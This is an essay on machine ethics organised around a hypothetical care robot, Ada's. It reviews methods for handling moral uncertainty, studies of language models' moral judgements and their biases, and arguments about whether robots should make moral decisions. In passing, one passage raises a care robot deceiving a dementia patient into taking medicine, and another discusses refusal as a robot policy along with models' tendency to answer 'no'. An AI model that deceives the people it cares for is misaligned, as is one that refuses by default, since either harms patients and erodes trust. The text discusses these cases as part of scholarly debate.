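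Ursula starts with A. Two of the three theories favour swapping it for B, two favour swapping B for C, and two favour swapping C for the spoiled version of A. She makes all three swaps and ends up with something every theory ranks below A. This happens because the rule depends on how likely each swap is to be right but not on how much is at stake.

### The problem of scale

Expected choiceworthiness takes account of stakes only if the theories' scores are on the same scale. If the designer multiplies all the welfare scores by ten, telling the daughter scores highest, with 44 against 37.6 for talking first. Dividing them by ten instead puts keeping quiet narrowly ahead, with 2.0 against 1.96. Neither change alters the welfare view, because the options keep the same order and their scores keep the same proportions, like a switch from metres to centimetres.

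Susan's case avoids this because both of her views use welfare as the measure and differ only on whose welfare counts. Ada's case has no common unit, so somebody has to decide how much health is worth one broken confidence, and the designer was already unsure about that.

A badly chosen scale can also let a very unlikely view determine the robot's choice. Newberry and Ord (2021) call this fanaticism in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose the designer assigns 1% credence to a view that scores telling the daughter at 0 and any delay at −10,000. This lowers the expected scores of talking first and keeping quiet by 100 points each, so the robot calls the daughter.

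One remedy is to standardise the scores. For each view, the program subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) use a version of this called variance voting to train simulated agents that learn from rewards. In Ada's case, standardising gives 0.49 for talking first, 0.02 for telling and −0.51 for keeping quiet. Multiplying the welfare scores by ten now makes no difference, because their standard deviation also grows tenfold.

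The remedy can let an option the robot would never take change which action it chooses. Suppose the designer adds a fourth action, forcing the tablet into Ada's mouth, which scores 0 on the welfare view and −100 on the autonomy view. Both scores are far below those of the best actions. But the −100 stretches the autonomy view's scale so much that the gap between its −10 for telling the daughter and its 4 for talking first almost disappears. As a result, telling the daughter beats talking first, by 0.90 to 0.69.

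Ecoffet and Lehman found the same thing in a simulated trolley problem. When they added a "doomsday" action that harmed a great many people, the agent never took it, but in many situations it stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. They also tried having the theories compete, each with a budget of votes. The doomsday action did not change this method's choices, but the method almost never chose a compromise, because the option ranked highest by the leading theory won however small that theory's lead in credence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that every method will have some such flaw, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting system without a random element either sometimes picks an option that all the voters rank below another, sometimes changes its choice because of an irrelevant extra option, or always follows one voter's ranking.

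### A parliament, or no answer

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be true. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates bargain and then vote, and a lottery picks the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

In Ada's case, the welfare view would have 60 delegates and the autonomy view 40. If they all voted for their favourite option, there would be a 60% chance of telling the daughter and a 40% chance of keeping quiet. For the welfare delegates, that lottery is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8, while talking to Ada first is worth 6. For the autonomy delegates, the lottery is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4, while talking to Ada first is worth 4. Every delegate should therefore agree to talk to Ada first. Each side makes this comparison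 on its own scale, so nobody has to measure health and confidentiality in the same units.

This is an attractive way around the problem of scale, but Newberry and Ord present the parliament as a family of possible solutions rather than a finished one. Bargaining may also be harder among more than two theories. If the delegates failed to agree, a lottery would decide whether the robot revealed what Ada had told it in confidence, and she could fairly object to that.

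Like the programmed theories, all of these methods depend on what the designer remembers to enter. If the designer had left out the option of talking to Ada first, expected choiceworthiness would have favoured keeping quiet, by 2.0 to 0.8.

The robot could instead decline to decide. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) mentions refusal as one possible policy for language models that face moral dilemmas. Refusal suits a chatbot better than a care robot. When a chatbot refuses, the person who asked can still decide, but if Ada's robot does nothing, her daughter doesn't find out. That is the best outcome on the autonomy view and the worst on the welfare view, so the robot has in effect chosen autonomy over welfare.

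### How language models answer

In 2023, Nino Scherrer and colleagues released MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios with two possible actions each. According to The Decoder, they tested 28 models on about 1,360 scenarios. Roughly half were easy, such as whether a driver should brake for a pedestrian. The others were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die at her request. The models were often undecided about the ambiguous ones.

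Newer models are more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models, ranging from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. In each scenario, one action broke a common moral rule, such as "do not kill". In the typical scenario, 19 of the 22 models had less than a 50% chance of breaking the rule.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the scenarios in up to three ways. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. A rewrite might spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with "your family". Each model answered each version 60 times, with different wordings and the options in both orders. Most rewrites made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and models that had firmly favoured the rule shifted about as much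 as the others.

For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the scenarios, each seeing only one version of any scenario. Their answers shifted about as much as the models' did, but in response to different details. People shifted most when the victims were family (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3). On average, the models were most affected by explicit benefits and least by family.

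A model that agreed with people about the original scenarios did not necessarily change its answers as people did when the scenarios were rewritten. GPT-4o mini fell into the same broad category as people (for the rule, against it, or undecided) in 65% of scenarios, while OpenHermes 2.5, an older Mistral-based model, did so in only 35%. Yet OpenHermes matched people's shifts better for two of the three kinds of rewrite. With only 20 scenarios, many of the correlations between the models' shifts and people's are so small that they could be due to chance.

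### Where people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether it was acceptable. The researchers had GPT-4o mini reword the posts to make it harder for models to repeat verdicts they had seen in training. They then asked each of ten models for as many judgements per dilemma as people had given, about 32 on average, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and models.

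When almost everyone agreed, the models' verdicts were close to theirs. When people were evenly divided, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. For example, if half the commenters approved of something, a model might approve 84% of the time. Even the best models often gave the same verdict in almost all of these cases, usually "acceptable".

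The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, which suggests that Ada's robot would be more likely than her neighbours to mention her right to decide.

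These figures, however, compare a crowd with a single respondent. Thirty-two strangers will give more varied answers than one person asked the same question 32 times, and a thoughtful person might well give the same verdict and the same two or three reasons each time. Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders did not close the gap. Mixing the answers of several models narrowed it a little, and telling a model which values people tend to raise on a topic narrowed it much more.

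The models' narrower range of values is unlikely to result from ignorance of the others. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models' checklists with the philosophers' in 100 cases. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's, though a language model did part of the counting.

A robot also shouldn't necessarily match the human split. If 60% of people would tell Ada's daughter, a robot that reports public opinion should say so. But a robot that called the daughter on 60% of mornings would be unpredictable for Ada without respecting both opinions.

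### A preference for doing nothing, and for saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines biases in language models' moral decisions. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the researchers compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would bring greater benefits, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting.

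A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in the question. A model with this bias would lean towards "no" when asked whether a robot should tell Ada's daughter, and also when asked whether it should keep Ada's secret, even though the second "no" means telling her daughter. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more everyday dilemmas, where people showed neither.

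An omission bias is defensible, since many moral theories treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, and a cautious robot might reasonably do nothing when it is unsure. These reasons don't justify a preference for answering "no", which can lead to opposite actions in the same situation depending on how the question is worded.

### Picnics, bad smells and labels

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether the mood of an unrelated passage or picture affects models' moral judgements. They chose 30 short passages and 30 pictures, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. They might show a model a passage about a picnic or a foul smell, and then a moral choice unrelated to it. They ran the text version on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1.

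In ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, adding an irrelevant passage shifted the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. The passages also affected easy scenarios, where Llama 3.2 3B was 30 points less likely to choose the clearly better action after reading an unpleasant one. Most of that drop came from adding any irrelevant text at all, since an unpleasant passage lowered no model's probability of choosing the better action by more than 9 points compared with a neutral passage.

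Mood mattered much more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. Instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help and made some models worse. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, was consistently less affected.

Shaw and colleagues cite earlier psychology experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passers-by less helpful. They did not test people themselves. The experiments they cite measured whether people helped a stranger, not how they judged a written dilemma.

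Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a few words of emotion to 4,678 contested situations, so that someone buys a puppy from a breeder "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen3 8B's ratings shifted most, by 1.21 points up and 1.15 down, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less. In a separate set of claims about what people deserve, the emotions reversed the ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no systematic shift.

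The results of both studies suggest that today's best models are more consistent than the small ones that produced the most striking figures. But a robot that has to work quickly, or without an internet connection, may well run on a small model.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. As a precaution, Sauter and Schirmer later averaged over several wordings and both orders, so labels are unlikely to explain their results.

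### Are dilemmas a fair test?

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers misuse dilemmas when they treat them as benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset with a way to score performance on it. In image recognition, if the data label a picture as a dog, there is normally a dog in it. LaCroix objects that in ethics, researchers have used survey data, such as the Moral Machine's, in place of facts, which is again the fallacy of common practice. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion and the principle of double effect. Such a case can help philosophers examine a principle even if they don't agree on the answer.

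LaCroix is right about studies that treat the majority's answer as correct. GPT-4o mini's 65% agreement with people, for example, doesn't measure how ethical its answers are. The objection is weaker against tests of consistency. Even if we don't know whether the driver of a getaway car should confess, we can see that a smell he noticed that morning shouldn't determine the answer. MoReBench also avoids much of the problem because it scores the reasoning and accepts different verdicts.

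A more general weakness of these tests is that most offer only two options, while the best option in Ada's case was a third. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their tests leave no room for compromises or requests for more information. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to answer, and the researchers told them to pick one of the available options. This made their answers comparable with people's, but it ruled out refusal, which might have been the most sensible response. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that GPT-4 and three other models tended to make more uncompromising decisions than people about whom a car should spare. The scenarios did not let either group look for a way to spare everyone.

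### Sensitivity or noise?

People's moral judgements vary too. For people and machines alike, whether a shift in judgement is sensitivity or noise depends on whether its cause matters morally, and experiments alone can't establish that.

Some cases are clear. A good nurse will change her mind if Ada turns out to be confused, but not because someone is mowing the lawn outside. Other cases are disputed. People are usually more willing to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five than to push someone in front of it to save the five, and *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced this kind of difference. Someone who thinks using a person as a means is especially wrong will regard the difference as good judgement, while a strict utilitarian will regard it as a bias the models picked up from us.

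Even some of Saim and Jiang's emotion words may be morally relevant. Remorse raised the models' ratings, although it is a negative emotion. It may matter even when the act is the same, because it suggests that the person has noticed the harm, and people often judge an apologetic offender less harshly. Shaw and colleagues admit that moral irrelevance is subjective. They left out passages about events such as a death in the family because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

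A factor can also matter for a person but not for a machine. Many people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, so it makes sense that they would break a rule more readily when the hostages are "your family". A language model has no family, so if those words change its answer, it is probably reproducing how people with families reason. That is useful in an adviser but odd in a robot that acts for itself. Ada's robot might have special duties to Ada, but only because somebody assigned it to her.

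When Reddit commenters divide evenly over a dilemma, some may have misread it or been in a bad mood, while others have weighed the same considerations differently and would do so again next month. Asking the same people twice would help to distinguish these cases. A judgement that changes for no reason the person can give is noise, while one that stays the same seems more like a considered opinion, though it could also be a prejudice.

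Developers can adjust a model's sensitivity, so they will have to decide how much they want. Sauter and Schirmer used the same kind of steering as Yu and colleagues to make Llama 3.1 8B more or less responsive to benefits, suffering or family, which lowered its scores on general tests by one to three points. But reducing a model's response to vivid suffering might also make it slower to detect that Ada is frightened.

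A designer could combine the two approaches by having a language model supply each moral view's scores and ordinary code add them up. In the original version of Ada's case, talking first leads by 3.2 points, so a small change in the scores would not affect the result. In the version where keeping quiet scores 2.0 and talking first scores 1.96, a detail as minor as a bad smell in the kitchen could change the result. The robot might then choose differently from one morning to the next, much as Winfield's robot dithered between two people it could have saved.

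## Should robots be kept out of moral decisions?

If a smell in the kitchen could change what a robot does about Ada, her clinic might reasonably decide not to leave the choice to the robot. According to Sharkey, we can respond to the limits of existing robots either by continuing to try to build robots with some ethical ability or by keeping robots out of situations and roles that call for moral decisions. She sees some value in the first, because engineers who try to program ethics have to spell out their assumptions about it, but she thinks the second is more responsible.

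### Better robots or fewer jobs for them

Sharkey does not oppose every robot that could hurt someone. An autopilot is responsible for people's lives, but it can land a plane smoothly without interpreting anyone's feelings. In her view, a job calls for moral competence when situations are ambiguous, have no single correct answer, and require some understanding of the people involved. A robot nanny has to decide when to restrict a child, and even a robot bartender has to decide whom to stop serving. Ada's robot has a job of this kind. Its task is also harder than that of a medical program that gets its facts from a doctor, because it has to interpret the social situation itself, as it happens.

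Sharkey's main argument is that robots fall far short of what such jobs require. The robots she reviewed in 2017 could each handle only a narrow range of situations. Wendell Wallach had suggested that engineers would discover the limits of moral machines by testing them. Sharkey replies that developers would rather show off a robot's strengths, and that the limits are usually obvious anyway. For example, she argues that nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for months to find out that it harms them.

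Sharkey also fears that calling a machine "ethical" makes it easier for the people who design and deploy it to forget their part in what it does. She borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Johnson: a landmine explodes with nobody at the controls, yet the people who designed and laid it are responsible. They would still be responsible if the mine assessed its surroundings before exploding.

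The argument from narrowness is weaker now, because a language model can discuss almost anything that might happen in Ada's kitchen. The reply to Wallach is weaker too. The limits of a robot that can only stop others falling into a hole are obvious, but nobody could have guessed without a test that o3 would usually shoot the android when given a text summary and never in the game. Sharkey's caution may therefore be more justified now than when she wrote, because owners have less warning of where a robot will fail when it seems able to handle everything.

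### The reasons for building moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that the burden of proof should lie with those who build such agents, which are machines that make moral judgements and act on them without a person deciding each case. They reject every reason they examine that researchers have given for building one, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan answer them point by point in *Making Moral Machines*. The Andersons, Winfield and five others do the same in the joint paper by Poulsen and colleagues, though these contributors often disagree with one another.

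Some researchers argue that robots will inevitably have to make moral decisions because they are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. In their example, lives depend on Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller may be at risk of a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do.

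Winfield agrees that explicit moral machines are not inevitable. In 2019 he thought the call for a moratorium was premature, because nobody had begun developing such machines commercially. Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, points out that Corti does only part of the operator's job. If a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task means automating the moral part too, though society can forbid this. Whether Ada's robot needs a moral role therefore depends on whether it assists a nurse or replaces one.

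Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that preventing harm from dangerous robots requires safety features, or restrictions on where people use them, rather than ethical reasoning. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and neither reasons about ethics. Formosa and Ryan agree that safety features are enough for a toaster, but they describe three situations in which they are not enough for a robot: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as autonomy.

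Fossa gives an example of the third. A patient who is very weak but clear-headed decides to stop eating and let herself die. A robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her is safe, but many people would think it was doing something terrible. The Andersons add that a robot minding a child might rightly push him over, hurting him a little, to stop him running in front of a car.

These examples show that we should want more than safety from a robot, but they don't show that the robot has to do the moral reasoning. The manufacturer could program the feeding robot to stop and call a nurse whenever a patient refuses food. Formosa and Ryan accept this, since they want machines to decide only where involving a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

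Engineers can no longer foresee everything a complex robot will do, so perhaps it needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead limit the environment it works in. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, but it can't hurt anyone because all it can do is make moves on a Go board. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, does its work inside a box, which is much safer than a humanoid robot moving plates around the kitchen.

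Formosa and Ryan object that confining self-driving cars to special zones would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. A robot that keeps Ada company can't do its job confined to a special zone either. But giving robots moral competence may not make them predictable. If a language model supplies that competence, the part meant to control the rest of the robot could be the hardest to predict.

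Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is contradictory to describe robots as unpredictable and also expect moral reasoning to make the public trust them. They prefer open algorithms, codes of conduct for designers, and certification. Formosa and Ryan think moral reasoning could increase or reduce trust. For example, a care robot might have moral reasons to deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine, and be less trustworthy as a result.

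Winfield also doubts that ethical behaviour alone would win people's trust. He wants an elderly person to be able to ask her robot why it just did something, or what it would do if she forgot her medicine. Ada could then have found out, before confiding in her robot, whether it would tell her daughter.

**Preventing misuse.** Some researchers want robots that can refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins show how hard it is to define misuse by describing a woman who has been drinking with her partner when he becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. Formosa and Ryan ask why a car that cannot consider her danger is better than one that can. Adam Poulsen would still keep the breathalyser simple, because its whole purpose is safety. He has a point, since drunk drivers would soon learn to get a more flexible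 car to start by claiming to be fleeing from someone.

A machine could reason better about morality than a person because it could be impartial and never tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that we could recognise it as a better moral reasoner only if we already had a standard of moral truth. Formosa and Ryan compare a human driver with a self-driving car, each of which must either hit a tree, killing the person inside, or hit a child. The driver can only react by instinct, while the car has time to take moral considerations into account. They say this advantage doesn't depend on any theory of moral truth. That seems right, provided that the car's programmers chose those considerations well.

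People who leave moral decisions to machines may also lose the ability to make them, a danger known as *moral deskilling*. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, but one doubtful prediction about writing is not much evidence about robots. Formosa and Ryan think it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just for the practice, but they recommend caution in care work, where people exercise important moral skills. For example, a young nurse learns how to respond to a patient's refusal partly through experience.

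**Understanding ethics.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that programming ethical theories will not explain human morality, which also depends on emotion, evolution and irrelevant circumstances. Formosa and Ryan reply that MedEthEx learned a rule that its makers say nobody had stated before. This is a fair reply, but researchers could learn just as much from MedEthEx without selling it to hospitals, so the moratorium on sales could stay in place.

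### Acceptable in some jobs but not in others

Formosa and Ryan conclude that people should stop arguing for or against moral machines in general and ask which ones to use, where, and for what. The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn took a similar position in an October interview with the Argentine newspaper Perfil (*Catrin Misselhorn*, 2026). She thinks letting machines make moral decisions is acceptable in some areas and wrong in others.

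Her reason is that the right decision depends on context, including people's relationships. In an emergency, a driver may save her own children first. But a programmer would have to make this a general rule for every car, and other people's children have the same rights. Programming the decision in advance also makes it harder for anyone to depart from it if it no longer seems right at the time.

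Misselhorn thinks that if machines are ever to decide who lives and who dies, the state should choose their algorithms, because it has a duty to protect its citizens and companies should not have that power. But the state would violate the same duty if it adopted a principle that sacrifices innocent people to save a greater number, so it could choose only among principles that do not. A difficulty remains, because a state that forbids cars to swerve into one person to save five has still decided who will die, even if it has not sacrificed anyone.

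Misselhorn, quoted in the headline, says machines should serve only to strengthen human self-determination. By that standard, it seems acceptable for a robot to remind a lucid Ada about her tablets and keep her confidence, but not to report on her. If she is badly confused, it is less clear what would strengthen her self-determination.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

Suppose the robot keeps quiet and Ada ends up in hospital. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), people usually hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as specified, and may hold the manufacturer responsible for one that doesn't.

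In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict what it will do, neither has enough control over it to deserve the blame. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought society must then either ban the machine or face a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is responsible for what it does. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons.

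This could justify keeping robots out of moral decisions, but the gap has several parts. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists four that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In Ada's case, these concern who deserves blame, who owes her an explanation, who answers to the public, and whose job it was to prevent the harm. The clinic can fill the last three by appointing a named nurse to review the robot's records, explain its decisions to Ada, report failures to the regulator, and switch it off if necessary.

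Culpability is different, because accepting a job doesn't make anyone guilty. But someone may be at fault for an earlier decision, such as buying a robot that nobody had tested on refusals, or ignoring complaints from other residents. A manager who can't predict what the robot will do can still know that it is unpredictable. If everyone took proper care, there may be nobody to blame. The same can be true when a well-tested drug has a rare side effect, and people don't normally conclude from this that doctors should stop prescribing drugs.

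Formosa and Ryan also treat the gap as a practical problem. A dog owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it, and lawmakers could give a robot's owner or manufacturer similar duties. They mention a proposal to charge everyone who uses a self-driving car a tax or insurance premium to cover the risks to others. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that sharing out risk should come before questions of responsibility.

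Insurance would pay Ada's hospital bill, but her daughter might still want someone punished. John Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for cases where people want to see a particular person punished but there may be no suitable person. He has also argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. A nurse might be glad of that relief, but so might a manager, who might then have less reason to replace a bad robot.

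The responsibility gap is a better argument for clear human accountability than for a general ban. It does support excluding robots where nobody has both the knowledge and the power to answer for them. A nurse who is nominally in charge of 200 robots but can't inspect any of them would only be a convenient person to blame. The argument is also stronger for weapons, since an unlawful killing may call for a guilty person as well as compensation. But it has little to do with moral decisions in particular. A learning robot that misreads the label on a bottle creates the same gap, while a robot that makes moral decisions by following MedEthEx's short, readable rule hardly creates one.

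### What people expect of robots

Most people seem to dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, report nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. They found that people objected partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind.

Yet people also blame robots for failing to act. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) describes three further studies of a dilemma in which a robot or human can save four people by sacrificing one. People blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, while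 the reverse was true for humans.

This pattern has exceptions. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, notes that it appeared in only two of those three studies, and only for mechanical-looking robots. People judged humanoid ones much as they judged humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* mentions a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which people applied the same norms to both.

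People do not always want robots to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about rescues after an accident. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of a robot that saved the two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern.

Everyday cases may matter more for a care robot. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018), 30 students talked to Immanuel, a robotic head controlled by a hidden experimenter. Immanuel described four dilemmas its "colleagues" had supposedly faced and what each colleague had done. The students rated how much blame each colleague deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows the median ratings and the number of students who preferred the first action.

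| First action, which the researchers classed as utilitarian | Blame for doing it | Blame for the alternative | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to an elderly man so that he exercises and eats well | 35 | 10 | 16 of 30 |
| Let a child watch a film that a parent has forbidden | 80 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Give a cashier's mistaken overpayment to an orphanage | 70 | 0 | 3 of 30 |
| Divert a train to kill one miner and save four | 30 | 50 | 24 of 30 |

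A robot that always took the first action would receive 215 points of blame. One that followed rules such as not lying and not causing harm would receive 60, and one that ranked values would receive between 40 and 65. Wächter and Lindner suggest that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation.

The result depends heavily on how the study defined the theories. A sensible utilitarian would consider what happens to a family when the babysitter ignores the parents, and might well forbid the film. The study also based its ranking of values on the students' own ratings, so the robot that followed that ranking was bound to do well. Only the film and the overpayment produced differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Those two cases are still informative, because hardly any of the students wanted a robot to break an agreement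 or keep someone else's money for a good cause.

A robot's appearance can also affect how people judge it. Laakasuo showed 624 people a photograph of a man or one of four robots, and had them rate the pictured agent's decisions in dilemmas such as whether to push one person to his death to save others. People thought the sacrifice less moral when a creepy robot made it than when the man or a pleasant-looking robot did. When the agent refused to sacrifice anyone, creepy robots got higher ratings. The effects were modest, and they did not appear in a second study, in which 221 visitors to a Finnish library saw computer-generated faces.

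Laakasuo also describes earlier research closer to Ada's situation. People accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected the same decision by a machine. They allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. It seems people can oppose some of a robot's moral decisions and welcome others.

For *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025), Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke surveyed 271 people in Sweden, most aged 25 or under. Each participant imagined one kind of robot, such as a surgical robot or a companion, and rated how much they wanted it to have various mental abilities. They generally wanted robots that could reason, plan and explain themselves, but not robots with feelings. Participants could also leave comments, and 16 of the 84 relevant ones raised moral concerns. Some asked who would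 decide what the robot should count as right, and one wrote that anything that can't be held accountable shouldn't make moral decisions. Another thought a robot needed some morality to stop people using it to hurt others. Because commenting was optional, the comments don't show how common such concerns are.

These attitudes matter to anyone who wants people to accept a robot, but they can't settle whether it should make moral decisions. A majority can be wrong, and giving a robot a nicer face doesn't improve its decision about Ada. The participants were also judging imaginary robots, often in emergencies that few care robots will face. Ada's own view deserves more weight than theirs because it is her kitchen and her secret. She might reject a robot that most people would accept, or prefer a robot to a nurse who talks about her patients.

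### Silence is also a choice

Scheutz and Malle point out that robots in society will face situations where harm follows whatever they do. Anyone who wants to keep Ada's robot out of moral decisions still has to specify what it does when she refuses the tablet. Fossa considers programming machines to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral judgement, but freezing would amount to keeping quiet for Ada's robot.

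The clinic could take the robot away, but whether that would be better for Ada depends on who would replace it. The Andersons and Poulsen stress that there are too few carers, and a robot that sometimes makes mistakes may be better than nobody. If a good nurse were available every morning, Sharkey's case for keeping the robot out would be much stronger.

The clinic could instead replace the robot with a pillbox that beeps at eight o'clock. The pillbox can't process Ada's request for secrecy, so it doesn't decide whether to honour it. But its designer has already decided that no one will be told about a refused tablet, whether the person refusing is Ada or a neighbour who has forgotten what the tablets are for.

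## Could people and robots explore ethics together instead?

Unlike a pillbox, a robot can talk to Ada first, which was the option that did best when its designer was unsure how to weigh her privacy against her health. Several philosophers and roboticists have gone further and proposed that people and robots explore moral questions together. As an argument, the proposal runs:

1. In a morally ambivalent case, nobody has the right answer ready to look up. People work out what to do by talking, trying things and living with the results.
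2. A robot that delivers a verdict cuts this process short, and takes it away from the people who have to live with the outcome.
3. Therefore, in such cases a robot should take part in the working out, and leave the judgement and the responsibility to people.

How much this argument proves depends on how one reads its first step, which may mean only that people don't yet know the answer. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) need only that weaker reading in *AI Moral Enhancement*. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, they doubt that people could check a machine's moral answers without already knowing the right ones. They also warn against a machine that always complies with existing norms. Such a machine would have advised Rosa Parks to obey Alabama's law in 1955, when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

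The first step may also mean that no right answer exists until people have worked one out. That is much harder to believe, and Parks's case counts against it, because the people around her had settled on a practice that was wrong. Similarly, if Ada and her daughter agree on something only because the daughter always gets her way, talking about it doesn't make it right.

A better reason for talking to Ada is that what she says can change what the robot ought to do. If she agrees that her doctor may know about the tablet, telling the doctor no longer breaks a confidence. The robot could not have achieved this through any calculation about Ada, because it requires her permission.

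### From a mirror to a partner

In "shared" exploration, a robot might be a tool that prompts someone to reflect, as a diary does. It might instead be a partner in a joint inquiry, where each side can change the other's mind about what to do and even about what they are trying to achieve.

In *Can robots make us better humans?*, Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) propose designing robots to help people develop good character, an approach they call virtuous robotics. Such a robot needs no moral agency, because it only assists, and no complex decision-making, because the user does most of the thinking. *To the future*, an article from UNSW, the Australian university where several of them work, compares the robot to a mirror that makes people aware of what they are doing. Its example is Kaspar, a child-sized robot for children with autism, which says "that hurts" when a child hits it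 and "that feels good" when a child touches it gently.

Ada's robot could act as a mirror by remarking that this is the third tablet she has refused this week. But Kaspar's lesson is easier to program, because everyone agrees that children shouldn't hit and a sensor can tell a blow from a stroke. Someone has to decide what Ada's robot should point out, and that choice will affect whether she thinks about her health, as she will if it mentions the tablets, or about something else, as she will if it mentions that she hasn't rung her daughter since Sunday.

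In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) describe a machine that helps a user reason about ethics by asking her questions. They contrast it with machines that people would simply obey and with machines that tell a user what follows from her own values. They think the second kind teaches the user little, so if the machine broke, she might decide no better than before. With the Socratic assistant, the user first proposes a solution, the machine looks for weak points, and the user always makes the final decision. The machine might question her facts, ask what she means by a word, point out a fallacy, or tell her where her view departs from common sense.

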